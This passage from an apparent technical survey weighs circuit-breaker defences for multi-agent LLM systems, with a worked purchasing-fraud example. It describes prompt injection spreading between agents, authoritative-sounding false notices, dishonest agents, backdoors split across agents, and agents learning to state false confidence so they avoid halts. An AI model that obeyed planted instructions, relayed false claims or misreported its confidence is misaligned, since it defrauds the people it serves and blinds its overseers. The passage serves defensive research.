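Another approach is to check where the text came from (its provenance) and whether that source may give the instruction, regardless of how suspicious the wording is. *PIPES* (2026) applies this check to the most specific source available, so a customer review on a shop's website would have the reviewer's authority, not the shop's, however the reviewer describes it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) starts from the agent's decision, looks for the text that guided it, and compares the authority of that text's source with the authority the decision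 requires.

Agents have to preserve a message's origin each time they pass it on. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) simulates agents that relay a notice by passing on the original, with its issuer and permission recorded separately. If the researcher in the purchasing company did this, the payer would see that the request to change the account came from a web page. However, the simulation doesn't show how well agents handle a genuine sender who exceeds their authority, because its genuine notices had both a verified origin and permission, and its forged ones had neither.

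A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not whether the content is true or the order is allowed. *PCM* (2026) tested a receiver that combined three existing sets of checks for messages and permissions. The receiver accepted 51% of the dishonest messages and rejected 16 honest ones.

Measured error rates for provenance checks are still high. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to test a set of rules that included provenance checks. The rules caught 69% to 80% of attacks and raised false alarms in 26% to 44% of harmless cases, depending on how the researchers categorised the tools. The study also found that the record of a text's origin must come from a trusted source, not from the message itself.

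Many false alarms come from incomplete records of permission. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs in which checks on agents' actions raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, but the recipient wasn't on the list of approved recipients. The purchasing company could avoid this by allowing account changes only through the supplier register, where a program can check them exactly.

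### When to hold a message and when to trip

Suppose a security firm emails the purchasing company a bulletin about the fraud, quoting the planted line. The researcher forwards it to the approver and the payer as a warning. Because the message contains the words of a real attack, a classifier gives it a score close to 1. If that score trips the breaker, payments stop and the warning never arrives.

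The breaker could instead hold only that message for a second check of its source and any instructions to the recipients. The bulletin contains no instruction to change an account, so the breaker releases it. If the agents send 2,000 harmless messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, the breaker holds 20 messages. At 30 seconds each, the delays total ten minutes. If each flag stopped all payments for 15 minutes until an employee reset the breaker, payments would be down for up to five hours.

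A hold does so little harm that even a weak warning can justify it. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied a first check of this kind, which reads a model's internal activity and sends suspicious text to a slower check. Adding harmless look-alikes to its training data cut false alarms on such text from 92–98% to 3–16%. The check still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, although it was less reliable in new applications.

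There is a good case for tripping the breaker at once if a trusted record shows that an instruction came from a source with no authority to give it, and an agent has begun to carry it out or pass it on as a request. A fault is then almost certainly spreading. Waiting for a second example would add little evidence and give the instruction time to reach more agents. Blocking the one message may not be enough, because the agent may have stored the instruction or sent it elsewhere.

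The main objection to tripping a breaker on every planted instruction is that an outsider could stop the company's work just by sending it one. Most planted instructions probably have no effect. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analysed a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant, and only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second fully succeeded. Such a breaker would interrupt work for hundreds of attacks that would have failed anyway.

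So the breaker should trip as soon as one agent is confirmed to have adopted an injected instruction. If it finds an injected instruction that no agent has adopted, it can discard the text and let work continue. This rule reacts only after an agent has been affected, which is too late if that agent can send money itself. Payments and other irreversible actions therefore need their own check before they go ahead, even when no message has triggered an alarm.

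### How often attacks happen in use

Benchmark designers choose how many attacks to include, so benchmarks can't be used to estimate the base rate of attacks. The best indication comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that a classifier and a set of text patterns had flagged as possible attacks. Three models voting together found an injected instruction in 58,036 of these roughly 1.09 million different pages, or 5.3%.

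The share among all the pages the agent read was presumably much lower. The classifier alone flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if it had flagged every page with a confirmed attack, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false. These figures are also for web pages, and an instruction on a web page reaches another agent in a message only if the agent that reads the page passes it on.

Laboratory results may overstate how easily attacks spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) notes that heavy traffic in real channels makes a planted message less prominent, and that many operators restrict what their agents can do. Both benchmarks of agent groups also used models from 2025 or earlier.

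Other results may make defences look stronger than they are. When Chen and colleagues revised attacks in response to each agent's behaviour, the average success rate reached 79%, although some of the original attacks had worked on only a few percent of tasks. Liu's tests used fixed attacks, so a determined attacker would probably be detected less often than in those tests.

A company can estimate its own base rate of injected instructions by having people check a random sample of its agents' messages, including those that raised no alarm. If they find no injected instructions in 3,000 messages, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one message in 1,000 contains one. That estimate may no longer hold if attackers take more interest in the company.

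## Experiments on false statements that spread between agents

A check on who may give orders won't catch a wrong account number, because the purchasing company's researcher is allowed to report account numbers. The message looks the same whether the number is right or wrong. To stop a wrong number, a breaker must be able to tell whether it is right, or at least whether it conflicts with something the company already trusts.

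### One false notice in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* followed one false statement through groups of three or four agents, built with six widely used frameworks. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the standing instructions of the agent that received the group's incoming work. They counted an agent as affected if it passed the notice on as true or relied on it, but not if it rejected the notice.

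The notice reached every agent in every run in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Reviewers and quality checkers in the groups did not reliably stop it. The notice advanced one agent at a time in chains, but reached everyone within three messages in groups that shared one conversation.

Agents normally treat their standing instructions as authoritative, so this test shows how far a statement spreads once the first agent has accepted it. A second experiment sent a false claim as an ordinary message. Stated plainly, the claim rarely affected the final result, although it did in 47% of runs in one set of mathematics tasks. When the researchers presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted 77% to 100% of final results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. A breaker can't block every message that mentions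 company policy, but it can check the claim against the policy itself.

The researchers also varied when they corrected the notice. When they corrected it at the second step, one round of work had already relied on it, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. The count rises almost by definition, because a later correction leaves more time for bad work to build up. It indicates how much work someone would have to redo if a circuit breaker tripped late, but it doesn't show that agents resist correction.

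### Why some errors shrink instead

Agents often correct each other's ordinary mistakes. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, with no attacker. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last. From one agent to the next, 55% of the claims became more accurate or less risky, and 7.3% became worse. But the agents also deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15% of claims, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

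These results are compatible with the spread of the false notice. Language models learn about DNA in training, so a later agent can recognise a mistake about it, but they don't learn a supplier's account number or where a company keeps its data. A breaker is therefore most useful for facts that the agents can't check from memory.

False statements can still mislead groups of more capable models when each agent knows only part of the truth. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), each of five agents saw a few of the moves an object made between containers. The agents could work out where it ended up by combining what they had seen. Groups running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5 reached a correct majority in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, but in only 14.2% when one agent gave false testimony.

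In another test with GPT-5.5, the dishonest agent testified and then left before the discussion. Groups still reached a correct majority 47 percentage points less often than when the same agent left without testifying, because honest agents had adopted the false account and kept repeating it. A breaker that only disconnects the source would therefore act too late. The operator would also have to withdraw the statement and trace the agents that had read it.

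### Watching the central agent

In LangGraph and CrewAI, two of the frameworks that *From Spark to Fire* tested, a manager hands out tasks and collects the results. When the researchers planted the notice with the manager, it reached every agent in both frameworks, but when they planted it with a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Each group had four agents, so both figures are below the 25% expected if only that worker had adopted the notice in every run.

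The communication graph can identify such an agent in advance. One standard measure gives each agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. Suppose a manager with score h exchanges messages with three workers, each with score w. Then h is proportional to 3w, and w is proportional to h by the same factor, which gives:

h² = 3w², so h ≈ 1.7w

The measure identifies the manager but understates the difference, since planting the notice with the manager affected 6.3 times as many agents in CrewAI and 10.3 times as many in LangGraph. The manager's influence probably comes from deciding which workers' reports to pass on, as well as from its number of links. The measure is based on the same mathematics as the spectral radius and fails in the same way for a one-way chain. In such a chain, a designer can instead count how many agents depend on each link.

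Larger networks show a similar pattern. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), unsupported claims spread furthest in networks where a few agents had many links, and least in rings, where each agent had only two neighbours.

An agent can also gain influence from its place in the speaking order. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three benign agents a false passage before a debate. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. If a company can check only some messages, it should start with those from the manager and from the agent that speaks last.

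### Checking a message claim by claim

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* sits between the agents and reads each message before delivery. It keeps a record of the claims it has confirmed and of where each one came from. Suppose the purchasing company's researcher reports that a supplier sells a desk for $1,940, delivers in three days and has an account number ending in 4471. The supplier register, which the company has entered as confirmed, gives a number ending in 8820. The defence would proceed as follows:

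1. It splits the message into three claims, about the price, the delivery time and the account number.
2. It compares each claim with the confirmed ones. A claim that follows from them is green, one that contradicts them is red, and anything else is yellow. The account number is red. The price and delivery time are new, so they are yellow.
3. It handles the yellow claims according to its setting. "Speed" forwards them with a tag that marks them as uncertain. "Balanced" verifies them only if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarises or makes decisions. "Strict" looks for outside evidence on all of them.
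4. Because the message contains a red claim, the defence holds it and returns it to the researcher with the conflicting register entry and a request to rewrite.
5. If the researcher keeps sending the same number, the defence stops returning the message after a fixed number of attempts. It removes the account number and releases the rest.

The limit on retries prevents an endless exchange between the researcher and the defence. But the payer now has an order without an account number and might search for one, perhaps on the same fraudulent web page. The payment software should therefore refuse the order until an employee confirms the number.

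A new supplier has no register entry, so its account number would be marked yellow. Speed would forward the number with a tag that the payer could ignore. Balanced would do the same, because the researcher neither summarises nor decides. Strict would look for evidence and could find the fraudster's page. If it accepted that page, it would add the wrong number to the confirmed claims and from then on mark the correct number as red.

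### Protection, lost work and cost

The researchers tested the defence on one framework for each of three layouts and compared it with three alternatives. In one, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. In another, a guardrail called AGrail judged whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder. The third allowed only approved routes between agents. A safe completion is a usable final result without the false claim:

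| Defence | Results without the false claim | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Approved routes only | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim check, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim check, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
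| Claim check, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

In 68% of runs with the guardrail, the false claim stayed out of the result but the group produced nothing usable. Replacing a message with a placeholder removes its useful parts along with the false one. In the purchasing example, the approver would lose the price and delivery time as well as the account number.

A third of the runs behind these averages used the plainly stated claim, which usually does little harm even without a defence. In the other runs, the claim check kept 86% of results clean on Speed, 90% on Balanced and 93% on Strict. Self-review kept only 6% clean, down from 32% across all runs, so it offered almost no protection against a claim that sounded official.

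The defence also had some weak results on LangGraph that the averages don't show. When the false claim was presented as company policy, the Speed setting kept only 58.3% of results clean, while the other two settings kept about 85% clean. When the claim was presented as a security fix, all three settings kept 76.7% clean, so Strict's additional verification prevented no more corrupted results than Speed did. A company would need to test the defence on its own framework before relying on the averages.

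Each step up in protection uses more tokens per corrupted result prevented than the last. Over 1,000 runs, moving from Speed to Balanced would use about 9.6 million more tokens and prevent about 34 more corrupted results, or roughly 280,000 tokens per result prevented. Moving from Balanced to Strict would prevent only 14 more, at about 1.9 million tokens each. These estimates assume that unsuccessful runs use as many tokens as safe ones. Strict may be reasonable for payments, but its extra token use would be hard to justify for a group that drafts internal notes.

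Balanced does nearly as well as Strict because it directs its checks at influential agents, but how many tokens it saves depends on the layout. In MetaGPT, where the agents form a chain, Balanced used less than half as many tokens as Strict. In LangGraph, it used nearly as many as Strict, probably because so much traffic passes through the manager. In AutoGen, where all the agents share one conversation, Balanced used almost exactly as many tokens as Speed, which suggests that it found few influential agents to check.

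The researchers also removed parts of the defence one at a time. Without splitting messages into claims, 40% of final results were clean, and without the screening and verification, 14.4% were. With detection but no blocking or return of messages, only 3.1% were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. These detection-only runs used 34,991 tokens on average, nearly five times as many as undefended runs. Alerts are useful for measuring false trips before a breaker goes live, as at Slack, but they offer almost no protection unless the system acts on them.

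### The missing healthy runs

Every reported run of this defence contained a planted claim, so the false trip rate is unknown. The results can't show whether the defence would be worth using in a company where false claims are rare.

The runs with the plainly stated claim give a rough indication of how often the defence ruins healthy tasks, because most of those tasks would have gone well without it. About 95% ended in a safe completion on each setting, so the defence can't have ruined many. But a group may finish its task even if the defence returns several correct claims along the way, and small error rates add up over many claims. If the defence returned 1% of correct claims, about 40% of healthy 50-claim tasks would include a needless return.

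*From Spark to Fire* reports a test of the small language model that compares claims. The small model marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model. It is therefore fairly good at keeping unsupported claims out of the confirmed record. But it gave 29% of all claims the wrong colour, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were correct claims marked red.

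Other defences block a lot of harmless work. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) measured this on six sets of ordinary tasks. A language model acting as judge blocked 17% to 54% of harmless debates, depending on the task. On coding tasks, these blocks lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. A detector trained on the agents' communication graph blocked at most 5% of harmless debates.

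According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), studies of defences for agents' memory rarely report the defences' drawbacks on ordinary traffic. Experimenters could measure these by running the same tasks with the defence on and no planted claim. If about 300 such runs produced no false trips, the false-trip rate would be below about 1% per run with 95% confidence.

### What a trusted value adds

An agent can detect a false statement by contradiction only if it has something reliable to compare the statement with. *OrchestraBench* tested how much this matters by planting faults in a chain of arithmetic steps that one Claude model worked through in stages. When a tool failed, the model always recovered by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered when the fault was a corrupted value, a conflicting result or a step taken too early. Retrying repeated the error because the fault was still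 there.

The researchers then gave the model that directed the work a trusted value from before the fault and permission to correct what followed. It recovered from 67% of hidden failures. Without the trusted value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as with simple rules or retries. The test was small, with 24 matched pairs of runs, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trusted value, not from the model's ability to notice that something was wrong.

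The result may not fully carry over to real groups of agents, because one model played every stage and an arithmetic error is easy to confirm once the correct earlier value is available. Still, the result helps explain why the defence in *From Spark to Fire* returns a message with the conflicting evidence attached. A request to try again without that evidence would probably produce the same account number.

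Additional agents help less if they have no trusted source. Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims before the group voted. It changed 2% to 25% of final answers, but it never made a group more accurate and made two groups less accurate. It ran only after the agents had stated their answers, so an earlier check might have worked better. When all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

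Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the object's moves. After reading the discussion, the observers reached a wrong majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and a correct majority in 32 runs, compared with 31. Such observers may give a reason to pause messages, but someone with first-hand evidence still has to settle the facts before messages resume.

### When a contradiction should trip the breaker

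A mismatch with a trusted record can be a much stronger signal than suspicious wording. Suppose again that ten of the purchasing company's 1,000 orders contain a wrong account number. The register covers 90% of the orders, and 0.5% of its entries are out of date because suppliers have changed banks. Checking for mismatches would flag nine wrong numbers and between four and five correct ones. About 67% of trips would indicate a real fault, compared with 14% for the breaker in the original example.

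If the register covered only 40% of the orders, that probability would still be 67%, but the breaker would miss six wrong numbers instead of one. Coverage affects how many faults the breaker can catch, and the accuracy of the entries affects how many of its trips are false. A company should measure both, and count an order with no entry as unchecked rather than correct.

One mismatch is enough to stop the payment for that order, but not every payment, since the register may be out of date. If mismatches appear in orders for several suppliers, the researcher or one of its sources is probably at fault, and the breaker should stop everything the researcher sends. Agents should not be able to edit the register, because one could enter a false number and the true one would then be checked against it.

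Most messages contain nothing so definite to check. *From Spark to Fire* found that claims in real logs are mostly yellow, meaning neither confirmed nor contradicted. A company can keep exact records of account numbers, contract prices and approved software, but hardly of whether a supplier is likely to deliver late. A breaker that tripped on every claim it couldn't confirm would stop most of the agents' work.

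Agents can instead label uncertain claims when they pass them on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted through five stages, each handled by a small model. When the models passed on only the text, 63% of claims kept their meaning if the same model handled every stage, and 31% did if five different models were used. When the models also passed on each claim's source, evidence and support status, 96% to 97% kept their meaning.

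The label preserves a false claim just as well as a true one, so it doesn't replace verification. But it keeps the claim recognisable, which makes it easier to check against a record later. The models sometimes damaged the labels, and one returned a complete label only 65% of the time. The breaker should therefore store the labels itself and attach them to each message. Software outside the agents can then block payments to any account number still labelled "unverified", whatever the payer decides.

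## Experiments on confidence and disagreement as warning signs

Most of what agents tell each other can't be checked against a trusted record. The breaker might instead use the agents' own doubt as a warning, tripping when an agent is less sure than usual or when agents that normally agree are split. But agents that talk to each other often become more certain without becoming more accurate.

### Four measures of confidence

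A language model writes in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the last one suggests doubt, though it may be about the wording rather than the facts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Last Step Matters* that closed models don't reveal these probabilities. Asking the agent to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler, and they did so at every step of a task.

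An operator can also run the same question several times and measure how often the answers match. If six of eight answers match, agreement is 75%. Eight runs take eight times as much computation as one and require finished answers, so this method is hard to use in the middle of a task. The same calculation works for a group of agents. If four of five choose the same supplier, agreement is 80%. But unlike repeated runs, which are separate attempts, agents that have read each other's messages may be copying one another.

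### Calibration

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. If an agent gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 50 are right, the gap is 10 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example it is 15 points, or 0.15.

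A breaker also needs confidence to be lower when the agent is wrong. An agent that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

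Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether a text supported a claim. After two rounds of discussion, their stated confidence only weakly predicted whether they were right (AUROC 0.606). Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those given with 90% or more, so a breaker that tripped on low confidence would have stopped the more accurate group. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, by contrast, accuracy rose from 74% at the lowest confidence level to 90% at the highest.

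### What an exchange corrects and what it spoils

Agents also correct each other, so interrupting them has a cost. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, measured both effects with 266 multiple-choice questions from a public collection. Two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, first answered alone and wrote out their reasoning. Each then read the other's reasoning and answered again:

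| Questions | Model | Right alone | Right after the exchange | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58) | Phi-3 | 60.3% | 93.1% | 20 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity (58) | Gemma-2 | 87.9% | 93.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning (110) | Phi-3 | 94.5% | 98.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Machine learning (110) | Gemma-2 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Networking (98) | Phi-3 | 83.7% | 91.8% | 11 | 3 |
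| Networking (98) | Gemma-2 | 90.8% | 89.8% | 5 | 6 |

In total, the exchange corrected 51 wrong answers and turned 16 correct answers wrong. Phi-3, the weaker model, gained the most. On networking, Gemma-2 lost slightly more than it gained from reading Phi-3's reasoning.

If losing a right answer is as bad as gaining one is good, a breaker should block a revision only when it is more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Of the revisions that changed whether an answer was right, only 24% turned a right answer wrong. Blocking every revision would have resulted in a net loss of 35 right answers.

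The monitor that Sakib and Das propose tries to pick out the harmful revisions. It first measures how far apart the two agents' reasoning is, as 1 minus the similarity of the two texts. It then scores each answer option o:

S(o) = λ₁φ(o, r₁) + λ₂φ(o, r₂) − λ₃δ(r₁, r₂, o)

Here φ measures how strongly one agent's reasoning (r₁ or r₂) supports an option, δ measures the unresolved conflict between r₁ and r₂ about that option, and the λs are weights. The option with the highest score is selected, so a revision is kept only if the combined reasoning supports it best.

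In the experiment, a third model, Llama 3.2, read the original reasoning and both revised answers and made the final choice. This final check added almost nothing to the exchange, since Llama 3.2 was right on 250 questions, against 252 for Phi-3's revised answers and 249 for Gemma-2's. Compared with Gemma-2's original answers, it corrected 18 and changed 13 from right to wrong.

Sakib and Das don't give the monitor's true and false positive rates, or the distance at which it should step in. Their results are good evidence that exchanges are worth protecting, but they don't show that distance between agents' reasoning would make a good trigger. The distance would also be near zero if two agents made the same mistake for the same reason.

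### Confidence that rises when the answer is wrong

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,300 tasks run with groups of mostly three to seven agents. Between the first and last rounds, stated confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93%, in groups that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points, to 89%, in groups that ended with a wrong one. On average, then, a breaker set to trip when confidence falls would have had less reason to trip in the groups that were wrong.

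Discussion can make agents agree more while making them less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared ten copies of a small model that discussed their answers with ten that revised them alone. On hard exam questions, the discussion groups of Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.1% agreement and 60.7% accuracy, while the agents working alone reached 81.7% agreement and 66.7% accuracy. In the most extreme case, agents running another small model, Ministral, were 98% confident on average after discussing mathematics problems, but only 14% of their answers were right.

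Two models arguing against each other can both become more confident of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models. The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance above 75%, although only one could win.

These experiments used small models or models from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Ji's GPT-5.5 agents, for example, largely kept their initial confidence. A rise in confidence can also be justified. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), models usually became more confident after an opponent persuaded them, and the discussions corrected 577 wrong first answers given with more than 90% confidence.

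### A sudden fall in confidence

A fall in confidence may mean that something has gone wrong, or that the agent has noticed how hard the question is. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 65%, 60% and then 55% as it tried different searches. At the next step it opened a page about the right man, and its confidence rose to 85% and later 95%. A breaker set to trip below 60% would have stopped the agent one step before it found him.

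Agents also often admit doubt openly. A breaker that tripped whenever an agent failed to give a definite answer would have interrupted 46.3% of Pitre and colleagues' debates. About half of the agents that gave no definite answer gave one in the next round, though not necessarily a correct one. The share ranged from 11% on medical questions to 75% on financial ones.

Tripping on doubt could also teach agents to hide it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state honest confidence with this reward:

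reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, stating c instead of p lowers the average reward by (c − p)². An agent with a 50% chance of success loses 0.16 on average by stating 90%. But if stating 50% tripped a breaker and each halt lowered its reward by 0.2, the agent would get a higher average reward by stating 90%. Operators could create the same problem without any training if they chose whichever instructions led to the fewest halts.

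A fall in an agent's confidence therefore justifies only a pause, with the breaker holding the agent's message until a person or system checks it. The check should bring in evidence, because more opinions may not help. When Pitre and colleagues compared groups on the same questions, access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while expanding the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

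Many errors, such as the wrong account number in the purchasing example, cause no fall in confidence. A shared error may not cause disagreement either. With two of the three models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, in more than half of the teams, all the agents stated exactly the same confidence before any discussion.

### Fast agreement without new evidence

Reid and colleagues describe two ways agents can agree on a wrong answer. Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake, or agents can move towards whatever the others seem to think. Ji found signs of the first. Two of the three agents had strongly correlated errors (0.86), and the second round of discussion added little, with a median score of 0.068 on a scale where 0 means that an argument repeats the first round's content.

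*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) gives an example of agreement that doesn't depend on evidence. Groups of very small models grew confident in claims at almost the same rate whether the claims were true or false. Four of the larger models rejected the false claims.

Fast agreement alone is a poor reason to halt, because agents also agree quickly on easy questions. In experiments by Pitre and colleagues, groups of agents that agreed in the first round, before seeing each other's answers, were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for groups that needed more rounds.

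Premature consensus, Pitre and colleagues' term for agreement that agents reach without independently checking the answer, isn't a reliable sign of error either. They found it in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but they used different instructions to label the two sets. In a fairer comparison of 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong result on the same question, it was about equally common in the successful and failed debates.

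They also trained a model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from the agents' answers and stated confidence. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its alarms were correct. Premature consensus occurred in 134 of the 304 debates, so the model's false positive rate was about 36%. If it occurred in only one debate in ten, about 17% of alarms would be correct, and by the cost rule a halt would be worthwhile only if H were nearly five times C. The alarm could justify looking up one source, but it would rarely justify stopping a whole group.

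A better signal would combine a rapid change of mind with a count of the sources behind it. Ji found that arguments with more new content were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the amount of new text agents produce would not be a suitable measure. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added. In its tests, agents that shared the same evidence accepted rumours more than half the time, even with a majority vote or a judge that could see the original material.

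Suppose the purchasing company's researcher finds an account number for a new supplier on a web page. The approver doubts the number and the price checker is unsure. The researcher repeats what the page says, and one round later all three are 95% confident. The record lists the same single source before and after the discussion. The breaker should stop payment for that order until an employee phones the supplier, and let the other orders continue.

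This pattern warrants a halt because the agents are about to act and more discussion is unlikely to help. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, groups that began with a wrong majority recovered only about a third of the time, and the longer a false statement goes uncorrected, the more work must be redone. The halt can cover only the action that depends on the agreement, and it should end when an independent source settles the matter. If the agents are only drafting an internal note, labeling the claim as resting on one source would be enough.

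### Long tasks with tools

Li and colleagues followed agents through web research that took an average of 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark, whereas question-answering tests usually take only a few rounds. Agents' stated confidence after finishing distinguished success from failure well, with an AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and combining several didn't help. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and their confidence in the earlier line did little to predict the final result.

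A breaker could therefore use an agent's stated confidence to judge the finished work it hands over, but not the messages it sends along the way. But Li and colleagues studied agents working alone, so it's unclear whether final confidence remains as useful after agents have influenced each other.

Confidence in each step also doesn't determine confidence in the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The task succeeds about 60% of the time if errors are independent, 95% if they all occur in the same runs, and only 50% if no two occur in the same run. In the paper's tests, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

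Hathidara used training to cut an agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. But the agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it tended to fail, and was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A breaker that relied on the agent's confidence would mostly stop hard tasks, including attempts that were going well.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tests consistently find search agents worse calibrated than models without tools, but that the effect varies with the type of tool. Pitre and colleagues' debates also don't cover groups of agents that work mainly through shared files and memory. These agents may never state a confidence or take a vote, in which case the breaker would have neither signal to measure.

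## Experiments on anomaly scores for the pattern of interaction

Agents leave a record of which agent wrote each message and which agent acted on it, even if they never state a confidence or take a vote. A circuit breaker can use this record without judging whether any message is true. It compares the current pattern of influence between the agents with a normal one and uses the difference, expressed as an anomaly score, as its trigger signal.

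### Ordinary messages in an unusual pattern

Suppose a planted instruction makes the purchasing company's researcher write in the order file that a supplier has new bank details. The approver repeats the note in its approval, and the payer saves the details in its list of accounts. On the next order, the researcher finds the details there and reports them as confirmed. Each message is ordinary office text, but together they form an unusual loop, because the payer had never influenced the researcher before.

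*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked one agent in a group of six through a tool and compared the run with an undisturbed one. No single agent's state, a numerical summary of the agent, changed by more than 3%, but the state of the whole group changed by 52%. Some of that difference may come from how the percentages are calculated. If the group's state is an average of the agents' states, it can change that much only when the agents' normal states nearly cancel out, so that the change is divided by a very small number.

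Some attacks may leave no clear pattern. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that splits a harmful payload across several agents, so that no agent ever holds all of it. Checks on single steps may miss such a payload, and detectors trained on agents' behaviour also failed to tell attacked runs from safe ones. The detectors that worked relied partly on surface features of the text, which an attacker could remove.

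### Earlier detectors based on the communication graph

He, Wu and colleagues (*SentinelAgent*, 2025) had language models check each agent, link and longer path through a group, and compared the paths with a list of known attack routes. They tested this on two systems and reported no error rates, but warned that treating every unforeseen path as an attack would cause many false positives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*G-Safeguard*, 2025) trained a neural network on labelled attacks. After each round of conversation, it estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised and cuts the outgoing links of suspicious ones. Miao, Liu and colleagues (*BlindGuard*, 2025) trained a detector only on normal runs, adding artificial distortions in place of real attacks. It gives an agent a higher anomaly score the less its output resembles that of the others. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding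 of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also scores each agent, and marks the words that contributed most to the score.

Training a detector on labelled attacks helps most when new attacks resemble them. When Miao and colleagues trained *G-Safeguard* on one kind of attack and tested it on another, its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with about 0.95 in their main tests. *BlindGuard* reached 0.73 to 0.79 on the unfamiliar attack. But every experiment had exactly three compromised agents, and the detectors always flagged the three most suspicious. In a healthy group, that rule would cut off three healthy agents. A score that measures how much an agent differs from the others also counts against an agent that is the only one to notice a mistake.

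A threshold taken from healthy runs avoids the fixed number of suspects. Shi and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the normal states of a group, so that a large reconstruction error indicates something unusual. They set the threshold at:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

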